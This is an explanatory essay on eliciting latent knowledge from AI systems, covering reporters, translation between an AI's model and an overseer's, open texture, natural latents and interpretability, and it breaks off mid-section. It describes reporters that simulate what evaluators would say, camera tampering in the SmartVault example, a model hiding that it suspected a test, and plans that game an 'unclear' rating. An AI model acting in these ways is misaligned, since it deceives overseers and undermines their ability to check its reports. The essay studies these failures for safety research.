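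There are theoretical limits too. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems, though they note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that learning can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It becomes possible if some minimum distance always separates them. One of their methods works much like a conservative reporter. Given a set *S* of familiar examples, it accepts the inputs in

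$$\mathcal{B}(S) \;=\; \bigcap_{\substack{D \in \mathcal{D} \\ S \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{in}})}} \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^{c} .$$

Each *D* is one hypothesis about where familiar inputs ($D_{\text{in}}$) and unfamiliar ones ($D_{\text{out}}$) come from, and "supp" is the region in which such inputs can occur. The method accepts an input only if no hypothesis that fits the examples places it in the unfamiliar region. If the true hypothesis is among those that fit, the method never accepts an unfamiliar input.

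How far the mirrored dog is from ordinary dogs depends on how we measure distance. If we compare photographs, it is very close to an ordinary dog, and the only visible difference might be a patch over the other ear. If we compare the positions of all the atoms, it is far from any ordinary dog, but any two ordinary dogs are also far apart. A measure that separated the mirrored dog from all the others would have to give special weight to handedness, and whoever chose it would already have to know that handedness matters.

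Unfamiliar inputs do change a model's internal activity. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with one wrong letter in some or all of the words. They examined its activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate components. When every word contained a mistake, nearly 30 per cent more components were active than for clean text. But a misspelt story usually has the same plot. Like the diamond's new position, the mistakes are unfamiliar but don't change the answers to most questions about the story.

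A reporter may detect that a question is bad and still not indicate this in its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, had some internal signs of whether a problem was solvable but often didn't express them. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models of the time on a wide range of unanswerable questions. The models did particularly badly on questions that left out necessary information or assumed something false, and reasoning training made them worse at declining to answer.

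In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared people with open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary fact removed. All the reasoning models were worse than people at recognising the unanswerable questions. The models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing, but then kept reasoning. Training several of the smaller models with a penalty for reasoning past that point improved their ability to abstain by 14.7 per cent on average.

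So developers can train models to admit that a question has no answer. But one more fact would make the mathematics problems solvable, whereas the question of whether the mirrored dog is healthy would have no answer even if a reporter knew the position of every molecule in it.

### Words that no definition completes

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this feature of words. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the other facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door. The animal looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and the way people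 use "cat" does not determine which.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague in everyday use, but a more accurate rule could fix that. "Gold" has open texture. It may be clear in every case anyone has met, yet people wouldn't know what to say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Adding a rule about that radiation would still leave other gaps that nobody had thought of. The owner of the half-replaced diamond could draw a line at 50 per cent of its atoms because the owner understood what was changing, but a dog owner who had never heard of molecular handedness couldn't have written a rule about mirrored dogs.

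Shapiro and Roberts point out that open texture often appears when something people took for granted turns out to be false. They cite Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which caused little trouble while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and brought it up. Once technology could separate these roles, it became pointless to ask which woman was the real mother. Speakers can respond to such a case by making a decision, letting the word have more than one sense, or inventing new terms such as "gestational mother". Similarly, when people call an animal "healthy", they take for granted that an animal whose organs all work can live on its usual food.

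Many philosophers would make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, because they expect science to settle the new cases eventually. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this, but they observe that people classify things for many purposes besides science. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have more reason to group them with oranges. Even if "diamond" is an exception, "healthy" probably isn't, because people use it largely to decide how to treat an animal.

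*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. In the cat example, if the creature's later behaviour revealed that it had been a different species all along, the word "cat" would have been clear enough, and the visitor would simply have been mistaken. A reporter needs to make the same distinction, because the overseer can fix ignorance by investigating, but can fill a gap in meaning only by making a decision.

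Open texture means that developers can't list every exception beforehand, but people can still recognise an exception when they meet one. At the paragliding event, people could see that the visiting pilot didn't fit the existing categories, even if nobody had planned for such a case. A reporter might also be able to recognise exceptions, by using the predictor to forecast how people would react to a full explanation of the case. If they would disagree, or ask what the question was for, the word probably no longer applies. ARC already assumes that a model that understands a question can predict how people would answer hypothetical questions that clarify it. An owner who heard the truth about the mirrored dog might never decide whether to call it healthy, but would refuse the operation.

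### Where "unclear" begins

People would hesitate over some cases more than others, so the reporter still has to decide how much hesitation is enough to answer "unclear". The slow exchange of the diamond's atoms raised the same problem, since no day was obviously the right one for switching from "yes" to "unclear". Adding answers such as "almost clear" wouldn't remove the problem, because any finite number of intermediate categories still leaves a sharp line to draw, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out.

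Some philosophers doubt that the border of "unclear" is unclear in this way. Crispin Wright concludes that no case is definitely borderline. Diana Raffman offers evidence that calling a case borderline is always optional, since a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If they are right, "unclear" is never the only correct answer, so developers couldn't mark a reporter wrong for saying "yes" or "no". Bobzien (2013) defends borderline cases of borderline cases in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*. She argues that those who call the idea incoherent or illusory have confused it with another kind of doubly borderline case, and that the paradoxes they raise disappear once we distinguish the two.

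A reporter can also be too quick to say "unclear". A snake's tail begins where its ribs end, but most people would hesitate if asked where it begins, and might assume that the question has no answer. A reporter that copied their hesitation would call a clear case unclear, so the forecast has to be about people who know the relevant facts.

The blurred border also causes trouble for the group's chain of retrained reporters. Suppose the question is whether the stone in the vault is still the same diamond, and each round adds a case with one more exchanged atom. Each new "yes" becomes part of the evidence for the next, as in the sorites paradox. The chain should stop at the last case where the answer is clearly yes, but if the clear cases have no sharp border, the meaning of the question doesn't determine which case that is.

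## How the cases differ: translating between the AI's model and the overseer's

The half-replaced diamond, the party guests with flu and the mirror-imaged dog all leave a reporter without a clear answer, but for different reasons. In 2021, before ARC published its report, Christiano worked out notation that makes the reasons easier to compare. He treated an honest answer as a translation, in which the AI works out what probably happened, converts this into the overseer's terms, and then answers.

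### Two models and a map

The overseer and the AI each have a model of the world.

- The overseer's model contains a set *S* of possible histories. Each history describes a whole course of events in the overseer's terms, such as which solid objects exist and how they move.
- A probability distribution *P* gives the probability of each history before the overseer has observed anything.
- A function *O* gives the observations that each history would produce, such as an hour of footage.
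- The AI's model has its own versions of these, *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′. They cover the same footage, but the histories in *S*′ might be about atoms.
- A translation map *c* takes each history in *S*′ to a history in *S*. It might group atoms into objects, or sort the AI's types of plant into the overseer's.

Ordinary language supplies one more function, Answer, which takes a question *q* and a probability distribution over *S* and gives a reply. The direct translator then computes

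$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c\big(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega)\big)\big).$$

It starts from the footage *ω*, works out which of the AI's histories are likely, translates each of them with *c*, and answers from the result. The human simulator computes

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big),$$

which is what an ideally careful person would conclude from the footage alone. This amounts to using a different map,

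$$c^{*}(s')=P\big(s\mid O(s)=O'(s')\big),$$

which goes from the AI's history to the footage it would produce, and from there to whatever a person would infer.

Suppose footage from the SmartVault shows the diamond on its pedestal. The AI knows about the plan and assigns 99 per cent probability to histories with a screen in front of the camera and no diamond. Since *c* maps these to histories in which the diamond is gone, the intended answer is that the diamond is probably not there. The overseer knows nothing about the plan. If they thought beforehand that the diamond was equally likely to be there or gone, and that an empty pedestal would produce such footage one time in a thousand, they should now be 99.9 per cent confident that it is there. The human simulator reports that confidence.

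Christiano looked for a property that *c* has and *c*\* lacks, so that training could favour *c*. Small changes seemed promising. If the screen slips a little, the AI's history has hardly changed, and *c* sends it to a history close to the original one. But the footage now looks wrong, so *c*\* jumps from "the diamond is safe" to "someone has tampered with the camera". A good map should perhaps satisfy

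$$c\big(f'(t,s')\big)=f\big(t,c(s')\big),$$

where *t* is a change such as turning the camera slightly to the left, and *f* and *f*′ make that change in the two models. Changing the AI's history and then translating it should give the same result as translating it and then making the change. Christiano couldn't turn this into a working method, because it is very hard to learn what "turning the camera" means inside the AI's model without already having a translation.

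He doesn't believe people really think this way, and he offers the notation only as an example of where existing methods would work poorly. He also assumes that the overseer's model is rich enough for an intended map to exist. The cases of the diamond, the party, the altered people and the dog each give a different reason to question that assumption.

### How the map fails in each case

| Case | What goes wrong |
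|---|---|
| Diamond, strawberry | Several acceptable maps give different answers |
| Miasma | No map preserves everything people used the word for |
| Altered people | The map is clear but drops something that matters |
| Mirror-imaged dog | Maps that agree on every familiar case disagree about a new one |

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of maps that fit the way people ordinarily use their words. A question *q* has a determinate answer about the history *s*′ if

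$$\text{Answer}(q,c_1(s'))=\text{Answer}(q,c_2(s'))\quad\text{for all } c_1,c_2\in\mathcal{C}.$$

This is Fine's test of truth on every sharpening, applied to translations. When a thief runs off with the diamond, every map in $\mathcal{C}$ gives the same answer. When a machine has replaced half the diamond's atoms, one map gives a history in which the original diamond is still on the pedestal, and another gives one in which a new diamond has gradually taken its place. Some maps classify the assembled strawberry by its structure and others by its origin. But every map gives the same answer about how many of the diamond's original atoms remain and whether the fruit grew on a plant, which is why a better question works so well in these two cases.

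It also matters that *c* translates whole histories rather than single moments. The untouched chair and the swapped one look identical at 7:06, so a translation of that moment alone would have to treat them alike. Because their histories differ, a translation of whole histories can distinguish them.

In the miasma case, *S* may contain nothing suitable. In the overseer's model, people falling ill together, something harmful in the air and rotting matter nearby are all parts of one explanation, and the flu at the party fits only some of it. A history with miasma gets the source of the illness wrong, while a history without miasma leaves the illness unexplained. Every map therefore gets something wrong, whereas in the diamond case the overseer could adopt either map and describe the facts correctly.

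The notation also makes ARC's verdicts about the party look less arbitrary. The map has to send the flu somewhere in *S*. If miasma is the overseer's only explanation for an ordinary outbreak, the map sends the flu to a history with miasma, and the reporter answers yes. The poisoning has a better match in *S*, because the overseer already understands poison. However, *S* might also contain histories in which people fall ill for some unknown reason. Christiano thinks real people's models have a lot of this flexibility, since someone can believe that something odd is making Alice cough without knowing what it is. The map could then send the flu to one of those histories, and "yes" would no longer be the obvious answer.

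With altered people, nobody disputes where the map should go. The difficulty is that it sends different histories to the same place. If tiny machines made Bob say "7", and an ordinary fluctuation in his neurons would have done the same, both histories become "Bob picked a number at random". In symbols,

$$c(s'_1)=c(s'_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{Answer}(q,c(s'_1))=\text{Answer}(q,c(s'_2))\quad\text{for every } q.$$

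So no question can distinguish them, and rephrasing doesn't help here, though it did with the diamond. Any useful map has to discard most of what the AI knows, such as the position of every bacterium. But what it discards depends on which concepts the overseer has, not on how much the overseer would care about the information. Christiano's argument from understandable consequences is meant to show that this is usually safe.

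Christiano also describes a milder form of the problem. Suppose the overseer asks whether Alice is sick, and she has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. It isn't clear whether *c* should round this to "sick" or "not sick". He thinks it would be better if the AI could explain what sort of nuance is involved, even if it couldn't explain its whole model. A reporter that did this would describe the translation as well as use it. He doesn't consider this necessary for safety, but it seems like the right behaviour, so he hesitates to train a reporter to learn *c* at all. Explaining the nuance would also suit the half-replaced diamond, where the most useful reply is that the answer depends on how many original atoms the owner requires.

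The mirror-imaged dog resembles the diamond in that two sensible maps disagree, one for each meaning of "healthy". The diamond's owner can choose between the maps, but the dog's owner has never noticed that there are two, so the owner's labels give no reason to prefer either one. Preferring simpler maps may not help, since both meanings are about equally simple. Once someone explains molecular handedness to the owner, the owner can settle the question by choosing a meaning, as with the diamond.

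### A moving pattern on a grid

In an appendix to its report, ARC works out one translation in full, for an imaginary universe that runs on the Game of Life. The people who live there see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these totals with a few types of object. One type has four cells and stays still, another has three and moves back and forth, and a third, type D, has five and moves diagonally. There are also catch-all types for confusing activity.

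The AI's predictor works with the cells themselves. It starts with a probability distribution over all the histories that obey the rules of the game, discards those that don't match the observed totals, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The direct translator needs a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for each type of object. To find the probability that a D is at a given place and time, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories with D's pattern there. The human simulator converts each history into totals, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and answers from that.

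The example also illustrates ARC's worry that imitating people may be simpler than translating. The dictionary has to list every cell in an object, so it grows in proportion to the object's size, while the rules people use to predict the object's behaviour grow more slowly.

One of ARC's sample questions is where the D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at step 34. The answer is (5, 11). Suppose a D's position is the top left corner of the three-by-three square it occupies at these two steps, with coordinates counted across and then down. For one of the shapes a D can have, the live cells are as follows.

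| Step | Live cells |
|---|---|
| 30 | (5,10), (6,11), (4,12), (5,12), (6,12) |
| 31 | (4,11), (6,11), (5,12), (6,12), (5,13) |
| 32 | (6,11), (4,12), (6,12), (5,13), (6,13) |
| 33 | (5,11), (6,12), (7,12), (5,13), (6,13) |
| 34 | (6,11), (7,12), (5,13), (6,13), (7,13) |

By step 34 the shape from step 30 has reappeared one square across and one square down. The question "Is there a D at (5, 11)?" therefore has a definite answer, which the translator can find by comparing five cells with its dictionary. This holds even though only one cell, (6, 11), is alive at both steps, and that cell is dead at step 33.

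For simplicity, ARC assumes that every question is about whether some place contains some type of object at some time. Its sample question goes slightly further, because it assumes that the D at step 34 is the one from step 30. This is harmless, because nothing else could plausibly have happened in four steps. But an undisturbed D would take 200 steps to travel from (4, 10) to (54, 60), which leaves time for something to interfere. Suppose a collision destroys it on the way, and a different collision farther along the diagonal produces a new D, which reaches (54, 60) at step 230, exactly when the original would have.

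The overseer can't use the dictionary to determine whether the D that arrives is the original, since its five cells match in either case. Suppose three histories are possible under the predictor's model.

| What happens after step 30 | Probability | Is there a D at (54, 60)? | Is it the same D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbs the D | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| A collision destroys it and a new one arrives | 0.2 | Yes | No |
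| A collision destroys it and none arrives | 0.1 | No | No |

The probability that there is a D at (54, 60) is 0.9, but the probability that it is the same D is only 0.7. A translator that used the dictionary for both questions would answer 0.9 to both.

A better translator could check every step from 30 to 230 and notice the gap between the old D and the new one. Besides the dictionary, it would need a rule for which sequences of patterns count as one object. "Each stage produces the next" works for an undisturbed D but, as with the gliders in ARC's toy problem, it gives no clear answer when a larger pattern absorbs one D and sends out another. So even with exact physics and a complete dictionary, the answer to a question about identity can depend on a rule that people in that universe have never needed to make precise.

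### When no translation is needed

Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, so they prove their impossibility results in a setting where the map, Christiano's *c*, leaves every history unchanged.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right in training. The rule "say whether the code is correct" therefore earns as much reward as the rule "say what the engineer would say". The two rules differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find. Their main theorem generalises this example by showing that flawless feedback in training may still produce an agent that simulates its evaluator.

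As with the mirror-imaged dog, two rules agree on all the training cases and then disagree. But here only one rule is right, because the flawed code really is incorrect, whereas either meaning of "healthy" would be defensible for the dog. The theorem is about whether training will produce a reporter that gives the right answer, and it applies even when nobody disputes what that answer is. Solving every puzzle about diamonds and dogs therefore wouldn't remove the problem.

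They also prove a more encouraging result for suitable environments. If an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to identify a variable's value, its honest answers about that variable are exactly the true ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. This again requires the question to be about a variable in the agent's model.

Even with shared variables, a question can need some interpretation. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that two people are in a room, a 30 per cent chance of three, and a 30 per cent chance of four. Its best guess is two, but the average it expects is 2.9. Friedl and colleagues list several things an overseer might want to know in such a case, including the agent's degree of confidence, and define an honest answer as the best guess. They could have chosen another definition, but developers can make this choice once for all questions,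 which they can't do for the meaning of "same diamond" or "healthy".

### When feedback reveals what someone wants

The choice between two meanings of "healthy" depends on what the dog's owner cares about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows exactly when developers can recover a person's values from feedback, even if the person sometimes misunderstands what the AI has done.

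They describe everything the AI might do by a list of features. For an action $\xi$, the vector $\lambda(\xi)$ records how strongly each feature is really present. For an observation *o*, the vector $\epsilon(o)$ records how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. The evaluator attaches a value to every feature, and a vector *R* lists these values. The real worth of an action and the score that the evaluator gives are then

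$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o)=\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle .$$

Developers know $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and the scores, and want to find *G*. They can't if some change to *R* would leave every score the same but change the worth of some action. Lang and Forré call the set of these changes in worth the ambiguity. It vanishes if every $\lambda(\xi)$ is a sum of multiples of the vectors $\epsilon(o)$, meaning that the evaluator's beliefs, taken together, cover everything that can really happen.

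Their example concerns computer code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator judges four pieces of code. The scores here are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
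| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

We can infer from D that the evaluator values validity at 3, from A that a syntax error is worth −2, and from B that simplicity is worth 1. The scores don't show what a vulnerability is worth. D contains one, but the evaluator missed it. An AI trained on this feedback could equally conclude that vulnerabilities are worth −5 or +5, and if it concluded +5, it would add them on purpose.

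One more example solves the problem. If the evaluator notices a vulnerability in valid code and gives the code a score of −2, then vulnerabilities must be worth −5. The evaluator is still wrong about D, but this does no harm as long as the developers know what the evaluator believed about D.

By the same reasoning, the owner's past judgements don't determine the value of the mirrored dog. Suppose the two features are "the organs work" and "it can live on ordinary food", and every dog the owner has judged is either (1, 1), with a score of 10, or (0, 0), with a score of 0. The owner might value the organs at 10 and the diet at 0, the reverse, or each at 5. The mirrored dog is (1, 0), so it could be worth 10, 0 or 5. No multiple of (1, 1) equals (1, 0), so the condition fails. Judging one dog with only one of the features would settle both values. But someone first has to list the two features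 separately, and an overseer who has never heard of molecular handedness has no reason to do that.

Since nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, Lang and Forré also ask when developers can use a different list. It is enough if a linear function $\Psi$ converts the developers' features into the human's, both for what really happened and for what the human believes:

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi))=\lambda(\xi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Psi(\hat\epsilon(o))=\epsilon(o).$$

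Lang and Forré call this a linear ontology translation, and it serves much the same purpose as Christiano's *c*. The developers don't have to know $\Psi$. They will recover the right values if it exists and their own list leaves no ambiguity, but a longer list may leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that future experiments take the features from the internal states of large AI models, partly because sparse autoencoders can already convert those states linearly into components that people can interpret.

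Their theory assumes that every feature has a definite strength in every situation. The feature "same diamond" could have a strength of 0.5 for the half-replaced diamond, but someone would have to decide that 0.5 was the right number. Developers would then know precisely what the owner wants and still have to choose what "same diamond" means.

### Which concepts carry over

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. The two agents make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with completely different hidden variables, or latents. The overseer's latent, $\Lambda$, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

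1. Mediation: $\Lambda$ explains everything that connects the two observations. Someone who knows $\Lambda$ would learn nothing more about $X_2$ from seeing $X_1$, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
2. Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

In a container of gas at equilibrium, for example, measuring the temperature of any moderately large region gives the temperature of the rest. Once someone knows the temperature, learning the exact positions of the molecules in one region adds almost nothing to what they know about the molecules in a distant one.

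The theorem assumes that the AI's latent also explains everything that connects the two observations. Under that assumption, the overseer's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's latent, whatever that latent is, if and only if the concept is natural. A natural latent always translates because any latent that explains the whole connection must carry anything that each observation determines alone. Conversely, the AI might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent, since either trivially explains the connection. A concept that is guaranteed to translate must therefore be one that each observation alone determines.

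The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second round usually shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, with an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which came up more often in the first round.

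The theorem gives some support to ARC's verdict about the flu. Suppose there is an outbreak at a very large party, and the two observations are the symptoms of two halves of the guests. Either half is enough to estimate how bad the outbreak was, and the outbreak's severity roughly explains why the halves resemble each other. So the part of "miasma" that means "whatever made this outbreak as bad as it was" should carry over into a model based on viruses. The guests' symptoms don't determine whether rotting matter was the source, so nothing guarantees that the part about rotting matter carries over. The theorem also doesn't help with the poisoner if the poison produces the same symptoms as flu.

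If the two observations are the chair's appearance at 7:05 and at 7:06, either one determines its colour and shape, but neither determines its identity, meaning which of two matching chairs it is. An AI may still keep track of the chair's identity, as anyone watching the swap would, but the overseer can't be certain that it does just because it predicts the chair's appearance correctly.

The most doubtful assumption is that the two agents make the same predictions. An overseer who doesn't know about the screen in the SmartVault predicts what the cameras will show much less accurately than the AI does. The agents only have to agree about the two observations in question, so the theorem might still apply to ordinary parts of the world. Even then, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have the hard task of discovering which words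 stand for which latents.

### A dictionary that makes every answer true

Wentworth and Lorell take the general problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that theories can make all the same predictions but describe the world in radically different ways. One critic of ARC's approach uses a related point from logic to argue that even an honest translator may be useless.

Training a reporter, on this view, means looking for a dictionary that connects human words to parts of the predictor and makes the labellers' answers true. Many dictionaries might do this. The one developers want connects "diamond" to whatever represents diamonds, but another might connect it to whatever represents eggs. Speakers of a foreign language correct people who are learning it, but the predictor gives no such feedback, so the labels are the only evidence of whether a translation is right.

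A false dictionary could easily fit the labels by chance. Suppose a predictor has ten million internal components, each on or off as if by coin toss, whatever the correct answer to the question. With 20 yes-or-no labels, about ten components will match every label by chance, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. With 40 labels, an accidental match is very unlikely. But if the reporter may use pairs, answering yes when exactly one of the two components is on, it has about 50 trillion pairs to choose from, and about 45 will match all 40 labels.

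More labels and a penalty on complicated dictionaries would eliminate most such accidents, as the critic accepts. The more serious worry is a reporter that works out what the labellers would say and then makes up a dictionary to fit those answers. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct one. This reporter would technically always be translating, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

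The best reply is that a translation has to match more than the labels. If a component represents the diamond, altering it should make the diamond vanish from the AI's forecasts of what every camera will show and what the owner will do next. Altering the component for eggs should change the forecast of someone's breakfast. A dictionary made up for one question would fail such tests on the next question. This test is close to Christiano's requirement that translating and making a change give the same result in either order, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to know which alteration to make.

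Researchers can also easily fool themselves with such tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that common ways of interpreting neural networks, including some that test causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. One obvious test of a reporter is to train it on a random network too, since its dictionary is worthless if it finds "the diamond" there just as easily.

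The critic instead suggests training the reporter to imitate experts who study neural networks piece by piece. These experts could follow each of the predictor's concepts from the moment it first appears in training, much as historians can trace the name "Neptune" to 1846, when astronomers gave it to the planet. The reporter would also learn any consistent mistakes the experts made, but it would at least be examining the predictor and not just the labels.

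These replies narrow the objection considerably, but they don't affect the case of the half-replaced diamond. A dictionary that confuses diamonds with eggs conflicts with what the predictor does, whereas both maps for the diamond are consistent with it. The maps agree about every atom, camera and later event, and differ only about whether to call the diamond the same stone.

### Turning a model's activity into text

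Researchers can now translate some of a language model's internal activity directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model. One copy describes a pattern of internal activity in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain as much useful information as possible.

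This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which "egg" meant diamond, and still reconstruct the activity perfectly. Both start with the model's ordinary English, which probably discourages this. In tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

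The method has also found things that developers hadn't asked about. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods, which is sensible given how the training works.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives priority to work that should help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so developers may learn less from reading what it writes. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve,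 evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly.

A written description can help most when the usual map leaves out something that matters, because the description isn't limited to the questions an overseer thought to ask. It might mention machines in Bob's brain even if the overseer would have attributed his "7" to chance. But it can only use words people already have, or explain new things in terms of familiar ones. And if the AI described the half-replaced stone as "the owner's diamond", it would be choosing one of the acceptable maps without telling the overseer that there was another.

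## Whether unclear answers can be treated as bad news

Even if developers train a reporter that answers "unclear" about the half-replaced diamond, instead of quietly choosing one meaning of "same", the overseer still has to accept or reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues think that when the question is whether people are safe, an unclear answer is already a bad sign. This is a large part of why they hope narrow questions are enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

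### Why ARC thinks narrow answers may be enough

Their argument has four steps.

1. People don't have to decide now what the best future would be. If AI systems keep them safe and give them room to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.
2. For now, the overseer only has to check that people are safe, which is much like checking that the diamond is in the vault.
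3. While the world is going in a good direction, this check involves no borderline cases or unfamiliar concepts, because people are plainly alive, healthy and happy.
4. So if it becomes unclear whether they are, something has already gone wrong, and the AI doesn't need to give correct answers about such cases.

The first half of step 4 follows logically from step 3. If people are clearly safe in every good future, then a future in which their safety is unclear is not good. But a future in which they are clearly safe isn't necessarily good, since people held in a comfortable prison could be clearly alive and healthy.

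An owner who wants the diamond left alone can likewise reject the slow exchange of its atoms without deciding whether the result would be the same diamond. The owner loses nothing by this as long as some other plan leaves the stone untouched. A commenter on the mirrored-dog argument similarly said that a planner can aim for a world where plainly nobody is burning in a volcano, even if it can't say whether some possible arrangements of molecules are people.

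### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

"How good are the consequences of this action?" is far from a narrow question, so ARC wants the overseer to compare people instead of outcomes. For example, you could compare the person you would be tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight with the person you would be if it doesn't. If one has missed a meal and the other has eaten, you would probably rather leave your decisions to the one who has eaten.

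You choose your favourite of the possible people the AI is considering. The AI then predicts whom that person would choose, whom the next would choose, and so on for a long time. Finally, it takes the action it expects the last person in the chain to like best. You only have to judge what happens over a day or so, while the last person may have learned enough to judge the distant future. You could also choose somebody else, for example if you were about to die, or even a machine.

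Narrow questions let you check whether the candidates are as they appear. Since you are choosing a favourite, you can pass over any candidate whose condition is unclear, as long as others are clearly well.

ARC's proposal only requires an AI to keep people safe, gain influence that they can use later, and understand that they would be unhappy to end up powerless. ARC doesn't expect the AI to predict in detail what people at the far end of the chain will want. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans, and that people will accept AI systems that mostly wait for them to work out what is good.

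People who become wiser over many generations will change, and today's words may not fit them well. An overseer who rejected every future in which it was unclear whether people were "healthy" might reject that growth too. The chain helps with this conflict in the argument because today's overseer judges only the near future, and later people judge later changes using the words they have by then.

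### A thousand patients and two treatments

An AI might be planning treatment for 1,000 people with the same brain disease. The overseer asks about each person, "Will this patient be alive and well in a year?" Plan A uses a familiar drug. Plan B replaces the damaged tissue with a device. In some patients, the device takes over so much of the brain's function that people who knew all the facts would disagree about whether the patient had survived.

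| | Clearly yes | Unclear | Clearly no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 900 (90%) | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) |
| Plan B | 600 (60%) | 390 (39%) | 10 (1%) |

If the overseer counts "unclear" as yes, B wins by 99 per cent to 92, but if they count it as no, A wins by 90 per cent to 60.

Choosing A sounds cautious, but it accepts 80 clear failures instead of 10. If the unclear patients are really fine, choosing A harms 70 more people than B would have. If they are as badly off as the clear failures, choosing B harms 300 more people than A would have. More generally, let a clear yes be worth 1, a clear no 0, and an unclear outcome *u*. The plans are equally good when

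$$0.90 + 0.02u = 0.60 + 0.39u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{30}{37} \approx 0.81 .$$

B is better only if an unclear outcome is worth more than 81 per cent of a clear success. It might be worth that much if the patient talks and laughs as before and their survival is in doubt only because of a dispute about identity. Counting "unclear" as no sets *u* to zero. This is simple and guards against one kind of mistake, but it treats that patient as if they had died.

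### What a search does with unclear outcomes

The choice of rule matters more when an AI searches through many plans. If "unclear" counts as yes, a plan's score is one minus the probability of a clear no. A plan can therefore score highly by keeping people well or by making it hard to say whether they are.

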